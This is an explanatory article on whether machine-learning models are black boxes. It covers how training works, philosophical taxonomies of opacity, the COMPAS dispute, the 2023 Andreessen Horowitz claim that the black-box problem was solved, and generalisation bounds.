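# Is a machine-learning model a black box if its mathematics is understood?

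## How a trained model is made, and what can be known about it

Machine learning is a way of building software in which people write a procedure that fits the rules for turning inputs into outputs to examples, instead of writing those rules themselves. Running the procedure produces a model. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots run on very large ones. Textbooks cover the probability theory, calculus and optimisation behind the procedure, yet the developers of a large model often cannot say what it has learned or how it will behave on an input they have not tried. Many people therefore call it a black box, a device whose inputs and outputs an observer can see, but not what happens in between. Others reject the description, some because they think the known mathematics has already resolved the problem.

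### The training procedure

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a supervised learning algorithm as a function that takes a dataset and outputs another function, the learned model. People write the learning algorithm line by line, but they don't write the learned model, which depends on the dataset.

To set up the algorithm, a developer chooses a family of functions, which is like a formula with blanks in it. The blanks are the parameters, or weights, and each way of filling them gives a different function. The developer also needs data, usually pairs of an input and the right answer, and a loss function, which turns the gap between the model's answer and the right one into a single number. Finally, the developer chooses an optimiser, the method for changing the parameters to reduce the loss. Together these choices make up the training procedure.

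*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces these ideas with logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no answer. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total z through the sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. In the book's example, the model estimates the probability that a film review is positive. The count of positive words has a weight of 2.5 and the count of negative words a weight of −5.0. With these and four other inputs, the model gives a sample review a probability of 0.70 of being positive. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so it is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative.

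Gradient descent, the standard optimiser, starts from some initial parameters and applies one rule over and over:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the list of all the parameters, t counts the steps, and L is the loss on the training data. The gradient ∇L contains one slope for each parameter, which is how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. The minus sign means that the parameters move in the opposite direction, toward lower loss. The developer chooses the learning rate η, a small positive number that sets the length of the step.

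For logistic regression, the slope for a single weight is (p − y) · x, where p is the model's probability, y is the right answer (1 or 0) and x is the input that the weight multiplies. Jurafsky and Martin work through one step with a review that has three positive words and two negative ones, which a person has labelled positive. All parameters start at zero, so p = sigmoid(0) = 0.5 and the error p − y is −0.5. The slopes are −1.5 for the positive-word weight, −1.0 for the negative-word weight and −0.5 for the constant. With η = 0.1, the new values are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the model's probability for the same review rises from 0.50 to about 0.67.

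After one step, the negative-word weight has moved in the wrong direction. The model now counts negative words as slight evidence of a good review, because the only review so far was a good one with two such words in it. Further examples will push that weight below zero. The update rule contains no information about films or English, so anything the weights come to reflect about either comes from x and y.

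*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows that each update lowers the training loss if the learning rate, η, is small enough, because to a first approximation the loss changes by −η times the squared length of the gradient, which cannot be positive. In logistic regression, the loss is also convex, shaped like a bowl with no second hollow, so gradient descent reaches the bottom from any starting point. After training, developers measure the model on a test set, examples that they held back from training, and if it does badly, they change the settings and train again.

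### One procedure and two datasets

Take an invented lender with branches in two towns, Northtown and Southtown. It wants the probability p that an applicant will repay, and it uses the model

p = sigmoid(w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2)

where x1 is 1 if the applicant has a steady job and 0 otherwise, and x2 is 1 if the applicant owns a home and 0 otherwise. Each branch has records of 400 past borrowers, 100 for each combination of the two answers. In Northtown, 73 of every 100 borrowers with a steady job repaid and 27 of every 100 without one, and owning a home made no difference. In Southtown the same figures hold for home owners and non-owners, and the job made no difference.

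The lender runs the same procedure on each set of records. Training settles where the slopes are zero. By the formula (p − y) · x, the slopes are zero when the model's probability for each group of borrowers equals the share of that group that repaid. Since sigmoid(−1) is 0.27 and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, the weights (w0, w1, w2) round to (−1, 2, 0) in Northtown and (−1, 0, 2) in Southtown.

| Applicant | Northtown model | Southtown model |
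|---|---|---|
| No steady job, no home | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Steady job, no home | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| No steady job, owns a home | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Steady job, owns a home | 0.73 | 0.73 |

An applicant with a steady job and no home (x1 = 1, x2 = 0) gets 0.73 from the Northtown model and 0.27 from the Southtown model. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, the applicant gets a loan in Northtown and is refused in Southtown. Both models use the same formula, loss, update rule and learning rate. Someone who knew all of these, but had seen neither the records nor the weights, could not tell which answer the applicant would get.

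Reading three numbers settles it. In Northtown w2 is zero, so home ownership cannot move the output, and in Southtown the same is true of the job. One can also follow the weights back to the records and see why they took those values. And because only four kinds of applicant exist, the table lists everything that either model can do. (An inspector who tried only applicants with neither a job nor a home, or with both, would find no difference between the models.)

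### What changes with billions of parameters

Deep neural networks are also trained by gradient descent. *The New Associationism* (2026) points out that linear regression and many other techniques minimise a loss over training data too, and that current deep learning differs in the class of functions it uses, which is deep neural networks. Jurafsky and Martin describe such a network as stacked logistic regression classifiers. Each unit, or neuron, applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result to the next layer. Language models are trained in the same way. Peyré (2025) shows in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* that predicting the next fragment of a text means minimising a sum of exactly the form used for labelled examples, with the fragment that actually came next as the label. Backpropagation, an efficient way of applying the chain rule of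 calculus, computes the slopes for all the parameters with an amount of computation comparable to that of running the network, which is why gradient descent is practical for models of this size.

In the lending model, w1 has a clear meaning because a person decided that x1 would stand for a steady job. A weight inside a deep network instead multiplies the output of another unit, which is itself a mixture of the units below it, and no one has decided what any of these units stands for. To know what the weight means, one would first have to find out what each unit responds to, and often there is no simple answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that single neurons frequently activate for several unrelated concepts, and that the problem persists in state-of-the-art models. A leading explanation, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) sets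 out, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them in overlapping combinations of neurons. This is possible because most features are inactive on most inputs.

A trained model can also be too large for anyone to read. Kimi K3, a language model whose weights became public in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Reading them all at one number a second would take nearly 90,000 years. The larger problem is that someone who finished would have a list of numbers but no explanation of what the model does with an input.

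A long computation need not be obscure in this way. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) compares neural networks with the program that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used in the 1970s to prove the four colour theorem. The program checked 1,834 graphs over more than a month of computing, far more work than a person could retrace. But because its programmers had written the steps, they could in principle say at any moment which graph the computer was on and which step it was carrying out. If a neural network learned to judge the same graphs from examples, an observer could say which graph the network was processing but, in general, not how it was evaluating that graph. Anyone with the file can look up any weight, but nobody can take in the weights as a whole, so in Duede and Davey's terms they are open to inspection but not surveyable.

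The path from data to weights also gets harder to follow. The loss of a deep network is not convex, and Peyré calls the theory of how gradient descent behaves on it "still largely unresolved". Where training ends can depend on the starting weights and on the order of the examples. Stein and Raidl (2026) collect experiments on this in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. In one, by Glorot and Bengio, a different way of drawing the random starting weights changed the test error by up to 12%. In another, by Koh and Liang, altering one training image too slightly for the eye to detect flipped the trained model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude that full access to the code, settings and data gives researchers a complete description of the learning process, but that even experts often cannot anticipate its results without running it.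 These experiments on image classifiers show that small changes can have large effects, not that they usually do. Stein and Raidl also acknowledge that it is arguable whether a new way of drawing the starting weights counts as a small change.

### Four objects of knowledge

"Understanding the model" can thus mean different things. One is understanding the training procedure, which textbooks explain well. Duede and Davey note that students in a first machine-learning course often have to program backpropagation themselves, and they find nothing mysterious in it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the limit of this knowledge in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

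The parameters are separate from the formula, stored as a file of numbers. Together, the formula and parameters determine the learned function, which maps inputs to outputs. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can compute the output for any input. More than one file can give the same function. In Peyré's formula for a two-layer network, for example, the output is a sum over neurons, so reordering the neurons changes the file without changing the function.

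Learned behaviour is what the function does across the inputs it may receive, described in terms people can use, such as "it turns down applicants without a steady job". The lender's table covers all of this behaviour in four rows, but no such table is possible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments, there are about 10^94 different inputs of just twenty fragments. Knowledge of the model's behaviour therefore has to take the form of general statements, and these need evidence. Matching outputs are weak evidence because, as Barez and colleagues stress, two models can behave alike while one relies on robust features of the input and the other on a shortcut that fails when the inputs change.

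The deployed system includes the model and the software, data feeds, settings and people around it. Suppose the form on the Northtown branch's website swaps the two answers before passing them on. The weights are still (−1, 2, 0), but applicants now get the decisions of the Southtown model. Or suppose a manager raises the approval threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. The branch then refuses everyone, since the model never outputs more than 0.73. Neither fault would show up in the weights. The model itself may also change after release. Barez and colleagues warn that when developers keep updating a model in use, an evaluation describes an earlier snapshot, not the model that is running.

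A developer can know the whole training procedure and have every parameter on disk. Does the developer then also know what behaviour the model has learned, or how the deployed system works?

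## What "black box" means

A developer with every parameter on disk can inspect any part of the model and may still not understand it. In that case, the model is a black box if the phrase means a system people can't understand, but not if it means one they can't inspect.

To an engineer, "black box" means that an observer can only send inputs to a system and record its outputs, an arrangement known as black-box access. The system itself may be very simple. In a second meaning, the observer can see everything inside the system but cannot make sense of it. Duede (2022) describes neural networks this way in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*. They are mathematically "fully transparent" because every weight can be read, but in general nobody can translate a network's whole mathematical expression into a statement about its subject matter, such as tumours or words.

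An open-weight language model is one whose parameters the developer has published, as the developer of Kimi K3 did. Anyone with enough hardware can run it, stop it halfway and read any number inside it. An engineer would not call it a black box, even though it may be unintelligible to everyone who inspects it.

A secret points score is the reverse, simple but hidden. Suppose the invented lender keeps the three weights of its Northtown model in a safe. An applicant fills in the form and gets a yes or a no, but could understand the whole model in a few minutes if she saw the weights. An investigator who knew the formula could work out all three weights without opening the safe if she could see the scores for three made-up applicants (one with neither a job nor a home, one with only a job, one with only a home), because each score after the first adds a single unknown. Real applicants get one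 try and may never see the score.

### Why an observer may not know

The sociologist Jenna Burrell published a much-cited list of three causes of opacity in 2016. Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* gives them as intentional corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the way algorithms operate at the scale at which they are applied. Disclosure ends secrecy, and training people or hiring someone who can read the code addresses technical illiteracy. None of these helps with scale, where Burrell attributes opacity to a mismatch between optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and human reasoning.

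The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes two kinds of black box, according to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026). Some models are too complex for anyone to understand, and others are proprietary. The proprietary models fall under Burrell's category of corporate secrecy and the complex ones correspond roughly to her category of scale, but Rudin has no category for illiteracy.

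The standard example of a proprietary black box is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) describes it as a trade secret of the company Northpointe. Doboszewski and Elder report that Rudin counts it as a black box only because it is proprietary, since its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand.

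Because the COMPAS formula is secret, outsiders have had to argue about what is in it. Journalists at ProPublica collected thousands of people's scores, along with their ages, criminal histories, gender and race. According to *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, they found that COMPAS had rated black people who did not reoffend as high risk twice as often as white people who did not. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) disputes ProPublica's analysis because COMPAS seems to depend on age non-linearly. It argues that machine-learning methods that allow for this find no evidence for ProPublica's claim.

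The two sides are partly talking about different things. One is the gap in error rates, which anyone with the records of scores and later offences can calculate. The other is whether the formula inside the black box gives any weight to race. Someone with the formula could check this directly, but an outsider can only fit a second model to the scores. Because race, age and criminal history are correlated, that second model may rely on race where COMPAS relies on age.

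### What the observer does not know

Burrell and Rudin classify opacity by its cause. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel considers only people who have both access and skill, which rules out secrecy and technical illiteracy as causes. She distinguishes three things these people may or may not know.

Functional transparency means knowing a system's algorithm, the high-level rules by which it turns an input into an output. Systems built without machine learning can lack it too. Programmers build large climate models out of many smaller ones, and over the years they add local fixes that make the whole model run but have no basis in theory. Users of such a model may not know what algorithm it implements as a whole, even though people wrote every line.

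Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, implemented the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors, including previously unnoticed errors in numerical integration.

Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the code would not reveal that. Creel also applies the idea to risk scores in criminal justice, which often use the number of prior arrests as an input. If people of one race are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct, the data is biased before the program starts, so an inspector has to know how it was collected. Publishing the formula of a score like COMPAS would end the secrecy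 but would not provide that information.

Creel notes that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides learning during training and the one the system learns. Someone with the weights of a fairly small network could trace how every neuron responds to a new image and so predict the classification. But the trace would not show why the network classifies images correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. Creel concludes that the network lacks functional transparency. Duede argues that neural networks also lack structural transparency, because it is unclear how the weights implement whatever algorithm the network has learned.

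Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, instead distinguishes how-opacity, which concerns how a deep network learns, from what-opacity, which concerns what it learns, as Doboszewski and Elder report. Boge argues that the two are independent because researchers can work on either one alone. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, for example, measured how much information each layer of a network carried about the input and the right answer as training went on. They could use an arbitrary pattern of dots as data because they were studying only how the network learned.

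Chang and colleagues did the opposite with simulated particle collisions. They altered the data so that a chosen physical quantity no longer carried any information, then measured how much worse the network became at picking out collisions that involved a hypothetical new particle. For one version of the particle, removing the information about mass was enough to reduce the network to guessing. For another, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off. They learned what the network relied on without following its training. Boge cautions that the physicists already understood the simulated data and knew which quantities to try. If a network picked up a regularity that no one had a concept for, they would not know what to remove.

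Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, proposed another pair of terms. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, the training data produced its parameters. He compares these two kinds of explanation to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. She might point to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or say that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had the disease.

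Training-opacity is close to Boge's how-opacity, but inference-opacity is less similar to what-opacity. Chang and colleagues identified which quantities their network used, but not how it combined them to produce its output for a single collision. Boge also thinks what-opacity is unique to deep networks, whereas inference-opacity affects other kinds of model too.

Søgaard classes both inference-opacity and training-opacity as kinds of functional opacity in Creel's scheme. This suits inference-opacity but suits training-opacity less well, because developers often fail to record the order in which the training examples arrived, and that order is a fact about one particular run.

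| What the observer lacks | Burrell | Rudin | Creel | Boge | Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to look inside | Secrecy | Proprietary | Set aside | – | – |
| The skill to read what is there | Technical illiteracy | – | Set aside | – | – |
| How the data led to these parameters | Scale | – | Functional, or run | How-opacity | Training-opacity |
| Why an input leads to its output | Scale | Complex | Functional | What-opacity, in part | Inference-opacity |
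| How the code carries out the algorithm | Scale | – | Structural | – | – |
| What happened in a particular run | – | – | Run | – | – |

### Søgaard's test

Critics have blamed the opacity of deep networks on five properties. The networks are very large, they compute with continuous quantities instead of discrete symbols, and they pass these quantities through nonlinear functions, whose graphs are not straight lines. Their inner units have no assigned meaning, which Søgaard calls instrumentality. They also learn from small random batches of examples, one batch after another, which he calls incrementality. Doboszewski and Elder note that Søgaard examined which of the five properties lead to which kind of opacity.

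To test whether a property makes networks opaque, Søgaard starts with a small model that people generally accept as transparent, adds the property in the most natural way, and asks whether the model has become opaque. He rejects the more obvious method of removing the property from a network to see whether the network becomes clear. A network with two sources of opacity would stay opaque after losing one, just as a book with a difficult subject and long sentences would still be hard to read if the sentences were shortened.

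He starts with a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes classifier. A decision tree is a set of nested if-else questions learned from data. One of his examples puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. A naive Bayes classifier treats each feature of the input as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the probabilities. Anyone can work out its parameters by counting cases in the training data.

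Size makes such a model inference-opaque. When a naive Bayes classifier judges a short film review, a person can grasp that eight favourable words outweighed four unfavourable ones. With thousands of words on each side, or a tree with a million nested questions, nobody can hold the reasons in mind. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* takes a similar view. Its strictest standard for transparency is that a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. By that standard, a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. But on Søgaard's account, size does not make a model training-opaque, because each parameter of a huge naive Bayes model is still a simple statistic of the data.

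Using continuous values doesn't make a model either kind of black box. Naive Bayes classifiers work with continuous probabilities, and people understand the small ones. A decision tree that tests whether someone is above a certain height and a certain age doesn't become harder to follow because those measurements are continuous.

Nonlinearity also produces neither kind. Decision trees are nonlinear, and simple tax systems contain the same sort of threshold as the units in many networks. Søgaard also chains two threshold rules. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30. The second takes that result and, if it is above 15, multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. Otherwise, each rule leaves its input unchanged. A reader can work out that the chain returns x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 for values above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 above that. A reader could not follow a long chain, but Søgaard attributes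 that difficulty to size rather than nonlinearity.

He treats instrumentality in much the same way. A hidden unit is a mixture of other variables, and people use such mixtures all the time. Mass is volume multiplied by density, yet a small decision tree that splits on mass is still easy to read. If a unit mixes so many inputs that nobody can say what it represents, he again attributes this to size.

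Whether a model was trained incrementally does not affect its inference-opacity, because a network with trained weights is exactly as hard to understand as one that got the same weights by a lucky random draw. Training-opacity, however, depends on how the model got its weights. Even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if thousands of examples adjusted both in a random order that nobody recorded. Søgaard makes an exception for procedures that are sure to reach the same result in any order, such as ID5R, which builds decision trees one example at a time. The lender's model seems to fall under this exception too, since its loss has a single lowest point and one can calculate the final weights from the records without knowing the steps training took.

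Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity, and that incrementality, without such a guarantee, is sufficient for training-opacity. He does not claim to have proved that size is the only source of inference-opacity, but he has found no small model that is inference-opaque. If he is right, replacing continuous weights with binary ones, or curves with straight lines, will not make a large network clear. Moderate shrinking will not either, because a network of a million parameters that loses 95% of them still has 50,000.

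One objection is that Søgaard adds the properties one at a time, while a deep network has many of them at once. Two properties that are harmless alone might be harmful together, or a harmless one might make a harmful one worse. Søgaard answers that some networks lack one or more of the five properties, and that other models combine size, instrumentality and incrementality but are not known for being opaque. His example is the online random forest, a collection of decision trees that learns from a stream of examples. But his own result implies that a large random forest should be inference-opaque too, and his conclusion refers only to small ones.

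A simple case also supports the objection. No one can survey a naive Bayes spam filter with a million parameters, but anyone can look up the word "refund" in it and see how strongly that word counts toward spam. A neural network of the same size has no such entry. Duede similarly says that very complex linear models remain intelligible part by part even if no one can grasp the whole. Søgaard has a good case that size is enough to make a model opaque, but the test does not show that all models of the same size are equally opaque. The difference between the filter and the network is large for someone who wants to know what one input does.

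### Opaque to whom, and for what purpose

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity in 2009 as a relation between a process and a person at a particular time. The process is opaque to the person if they do not then know everything about it that is relevant to what they need to know. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, builds on this definition and stresses that opacity is always relative to someone and consists in a lack of knowledge, so the same system can be opaque to one person and transparent to another. Humphreys also defines a stronger kind of opacity, in which the person could not come to know the relevant facts. Zednik points out that what a person could come to know depends on time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce the number of such cases.

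The relevant facts depend on the person's role. Zednik illustrates this with a system that assesses the risk of a loan. The bank teller who types in the details has to know to enter dates of birth with the year first. The employee who decides on the loan has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. An applicant may want to know which factors counted against her, and a regulator has to find out whether the system associates a foreign birthplace with risk. None of these people needs to know the weights, but the engineer who has to change the system's behaviour needs to know what happens between input and output. Even she may find a description of what the network represents more useful than a list of individual weights.

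Zednik argues that removing opacity for several of these people means "looking out" at the world the system deals with, rather than looking inside the system. A complete copy of the weights would not help a regulator who didn't know which input stands for birthplace.

Facchini and Termine also argue that a model's transparency depends on the purpose it serves, and they object to sorting models into transparent and opaque types. They imagine a molecular biologist who wants to know how certain mutations cause a disease. A decision tree and a deep network may both predict the disease from the genome, but the biologist will probably find both opaque because neither reveals the mechanism. In research on human vision, they report, scientists regard deep networks as more transparent than models made of explicit rules, because the networks also show how an architecture somewhat like the brain's could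 perform the task.

Opacity is also harmless for some purposes. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so some link was likely. They then identified the three geometric properties that mattered most to the predictions and used them to formulate a conjecture. The network gave them a reason to investigate those properties but played no part in justifying the mathematical result. Duede thinks its opacity would have been an obstacle if they had offered its predictions as the finding.

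When the alternative to a model is a person, Søgaard asks how transparent that person is. He imagines a doctor whose patients with sleep apnea have all, by coincidence, had bushy eyebrows, and who now diagnoses it too readily in anyone with bushy eyebrows. She may not know she does this, and no one can print out the steps of her reasoning. One can at least print every step of a network's computation, even if there are too many to follow. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers the doctor because she is transparent, though there may be other reasons to prefer her.

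Whether a model is opaque depends on the observer and the question, but once both are specified, it is a matter of fact whether the observer knows enough to answer. Some opacity is nearly universal, because large networks are too big for anyone to follow, including their developers.

### Four cases

The table covers two observers, an outsider who wants to look inside the system and an expert who already can. The expert's question is why, in general, the system gives the outputs it does.

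| System | Can an outsider see inside? | Could an expert with full access say why it gives its outputs? | Main source of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small published decision tree | Yes | Yes | None for this question, except to someone who cannot read the tree |
| COMPAS | No | Probably, going by its documentation | Secrecy |
| Open-weight language model | Yes, as far as the parameters go | Not in general | Scale |
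| Closed language model | No | Not in general | Secrecy and scale |

The table's entry for the decision tree applies only to the question listed there. The published tree does not show whether its training data was gathered carelessly or, if it predicts a disease, what causes the disease.

Facchini and Termine distinguish between access to the training data, the training process and the learned model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the learned model but can keep the training data private. An outsider may then be able to read every parameter but have no way to find out which texts shaped them.

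A closed language model runs on its company's own computers, and customers can only send it text and receive text back, so to them it is a black box in the engineer's sense. The company's own researchers can see the parameters but still find the model unintelligible, as an open-weight model is to everyone. If the company published the parameters, outsiders with enough hardware could examine them too, but neither group could yet say, in general, why the model gives the answers it does.

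## The argument that known mathematics means no black box

Some people deny that a neural network can be a black box, because nothing in its mathematics is secret or mysterious. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People understand the mathematics of the model.
2. Anyone who understands the mathematics of a system understands the system.
3. Therefore people understand the model, and it is not a black box.

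The conclusion follows as long as "the mathematics" and "understand" keep the same meaning from one line to the next.

An essay from the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues this view forcefully. It replies to an interview about ChatGPT in which the psychologist Jordan Peterson called the system "too complex to model" and Brian Roemmele said that nobody really understands what its "hidden layer" is doing. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's parameters, and the essay grants that the product is a black box in that sense. But it argues that someone who had the parameters could follow every step, seeing exactly which numbers the program adds and multiplies and which nonlinear functions it applies to the results. Even when a chatbot picks a word at random, the computer uses a pseudorandom generator, a fixed calculation whose results only look random, so anyone who knew its starting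 value could reproduce the choice.

The essay is also right that the arithmetic in hidden layers is no more mysterious than anywhere else in the network. A hidden layer is any layer other than the input and output layers.

The essay then argues that critics who complain that networks lack "interpretability" should say what they mean, because nobody has given a rigorous definition of the word. There is indeed no single agreed definition. But two criteria are fairly exact: Søgaard's inference-opacity, and the standard that a person should be able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. One can check whether a particular model meets either of them. The essay's own claim that people know the inner workings of these models very well depends on an equally undefined idea of knowing them.

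The argument is weakest where it moves from accuracy to understanding. The essay argues that data is what people don't understand and that models are what they use to understand it. It concludes that deep networks, as the most accurate models, must be the most understandable. But if the invented lender bought a network that predicted every repayment correctly, the lender would know who was going to repay and might still not know why.

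Peterson also said that researchers generally can't simplify what a network learns into something like an algorithm. The essay answers that every network already is an algorithm, since a computer can run it. That is true, but Peterson presumably meant a shorter set of steps that a person could follow, as "approve anyone with a steady job" sums up the Northtown model.

### Andreessen Horowitz's claim

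In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US government that the industry had recently opened the black box. This claim is easy to confuse with the Mises Institute's view that there never was a black box, but Andreessen Horowitz accepted that there had been one. Whether the claim is true depends on what research into the insides of networks had achieved by 2023, so textbook mathematics can't settle it.

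The firm sent President Biden a letter just after he signed an executive order on AI. It feared that reporting duties would make new technology harder and more expensive to develop (Stars and Stripes, 2023). *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the letter. The firm wrote that advocates of safety guidelines often mention the black-box nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It did not name the advancements in the letter. It later made the same claim to the UK Parliament.

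The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. Stars and Stripes also lists the chief executives Amjad Masad of Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. On 6 December Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, repeated the claim to a US Senate forum. He wrote in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that the industry's recent advances "have now solved this problem".

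Casado needed the claim for his defence of open-source AI. He argued that open software is safer because thousands or even millions of people read each line and look for flaws. That works for ordinary code. But the main thing a developer releases with an open language model is a file of weights, and a fault in the model's behaviour doesn't sit on a line where a reviewer could spot it. If nobody can read the weights, the many readers can check the program that runs the model but not what the model has learned. (They can still experiment on it, which is a real advantage over a closed model.)

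Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads this work at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. *Lies and deception*, an article the journalist Garrison Lovely co-wrote in 2024, quotes him calling it "massively against the scientific consensus". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say that people don't understand how neural networks work.

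Two of the people behind the claim then admitted it was wrong. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", though he didn't care much about the issue. Casado acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. *Lies and deception* reports that he still had the claim pinned to his Twitter timeline months later, and that neither he nor Andreessen Horowitz responded to a request for comment. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that nobody is known to have corrected the record with either government. Both sources oppose the firm on AI policy, but the admissions came from people on the firm's side of the debate.

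None of this refutes the argument from known mathematics, which doesn't rely on any recent advance.

### What learning theory can explain

People understand the update rule of gradient descent, but explaining why a model generalises, meaning that it does well on inputs that were not in its training data, takes further mathematics. A model is useful only if it generalises. Learning theorists study the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its true error, which is the probability that it gets a new example wrong.

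Suppose that training picks one function from a class H with a finite number of members, |H|, and that the n training examples come independently from the same source as future inputs. For a single function that someone chose in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the chance of a gap larger than ε at no more than 2e^(−2nε²). But training chooses the function after seeing the examples, so it may land on one that was merely lucky. To cover this, the theorist adds up the chances for every function in the class, which gives at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Setting that total equal to a small risk δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

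gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples and a 5% risk (δ = 0.05), the bound for a class of 2^20 functions, about a million, is 0.013, so the true error is within 1.3 percentage points of the training error. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, could represent up to 2^32,000,000 functions, which raises the bound to about 15. Error rates run from 0 to 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 and a bound of 15 gives no information about it. The developer would need more than a billion examples to bring the bound down to 0.1.

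Theorists call a bound like this vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that classical bounds are often vacuous for large language models, which have thousands of times more parameters than the network in this example.

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) made it hard to believe that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the class. If it did, the right number to put into the formula would be much lower, and the count would exaggerate the problem. Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced all the labels with random ones, so that a photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck" or "ship". Then they trained standard networks on it without changing any settings.

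The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. On new photographs they were wrong 90% of the time, the same error rate as guessing among ten categories. When the researchers corrupted only some of the labels, the test error rose toward 90% as the corrupted share grew. The networks began to converge even sooner when the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out why this was a problem for the classical explanation. If training could reach only a simple set of functions, the gap between training error and true error would have to be small. Nobody can predict random labels, so the true error had to be high, and a small gap would have made the training error high too. The training error was zero, so the set of functions training can reach is not simple. Yet the same networks generalise well when the labels are real.

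Theorists also could not explain generalisation by regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a model from fitting its data too closely. Zhang and colleagues found that regularisation may help but is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the error on new data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that proving an optimiser converges to zero training loss may give no information about generalisation, because the optimiser did so on random labels as well as on real ones.

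That was the position ten years ago, and theorists have since made progress. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that long-standing tools can explain the behaviour that seemed so odd. The formula above treats all functions in the class alike. Instead, one can give each function h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data, with higher probabilities for simpler functions. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(h)):

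gap ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

If every function has the same prior probability, this bound is the same as the old one. But the prior can instead depend on compressibility, so that a function that fits into a file of b bits has a probability of about 2^(−b). A network with a million parameters may then get a useful guarantee if the function it has learned fits into a much smaller file. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from single functions to probability distributions over functions. As *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, such a bound depends on the prior and on training performance, and it applies however the developer found the function.

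Suppose that a network trained on 50,000 photographs with their real labels has learned a function that fits into 1,000 bytes. The bound on the gap is then about 0.24, which is loose but not vacuous. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels has to store them, and with ten categories this almost certainly takes around 166,000 bits. Its bound is about 1.07, which guarantees nothing. A large bound is correct here, since the actual gap was 0.9. The two networks can have the same size and architecture, and their bounds differ because the first network's function compresses much further.

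Wilson calls the underlying principle a soft inductive bias. Developers can use a very flexible family of functions as long as there is some preference for the simpler ones among those that fit the data. He adds that many kinds of model besides neural networks can have such a bias, and that they show the same supposedly strange behaviour.

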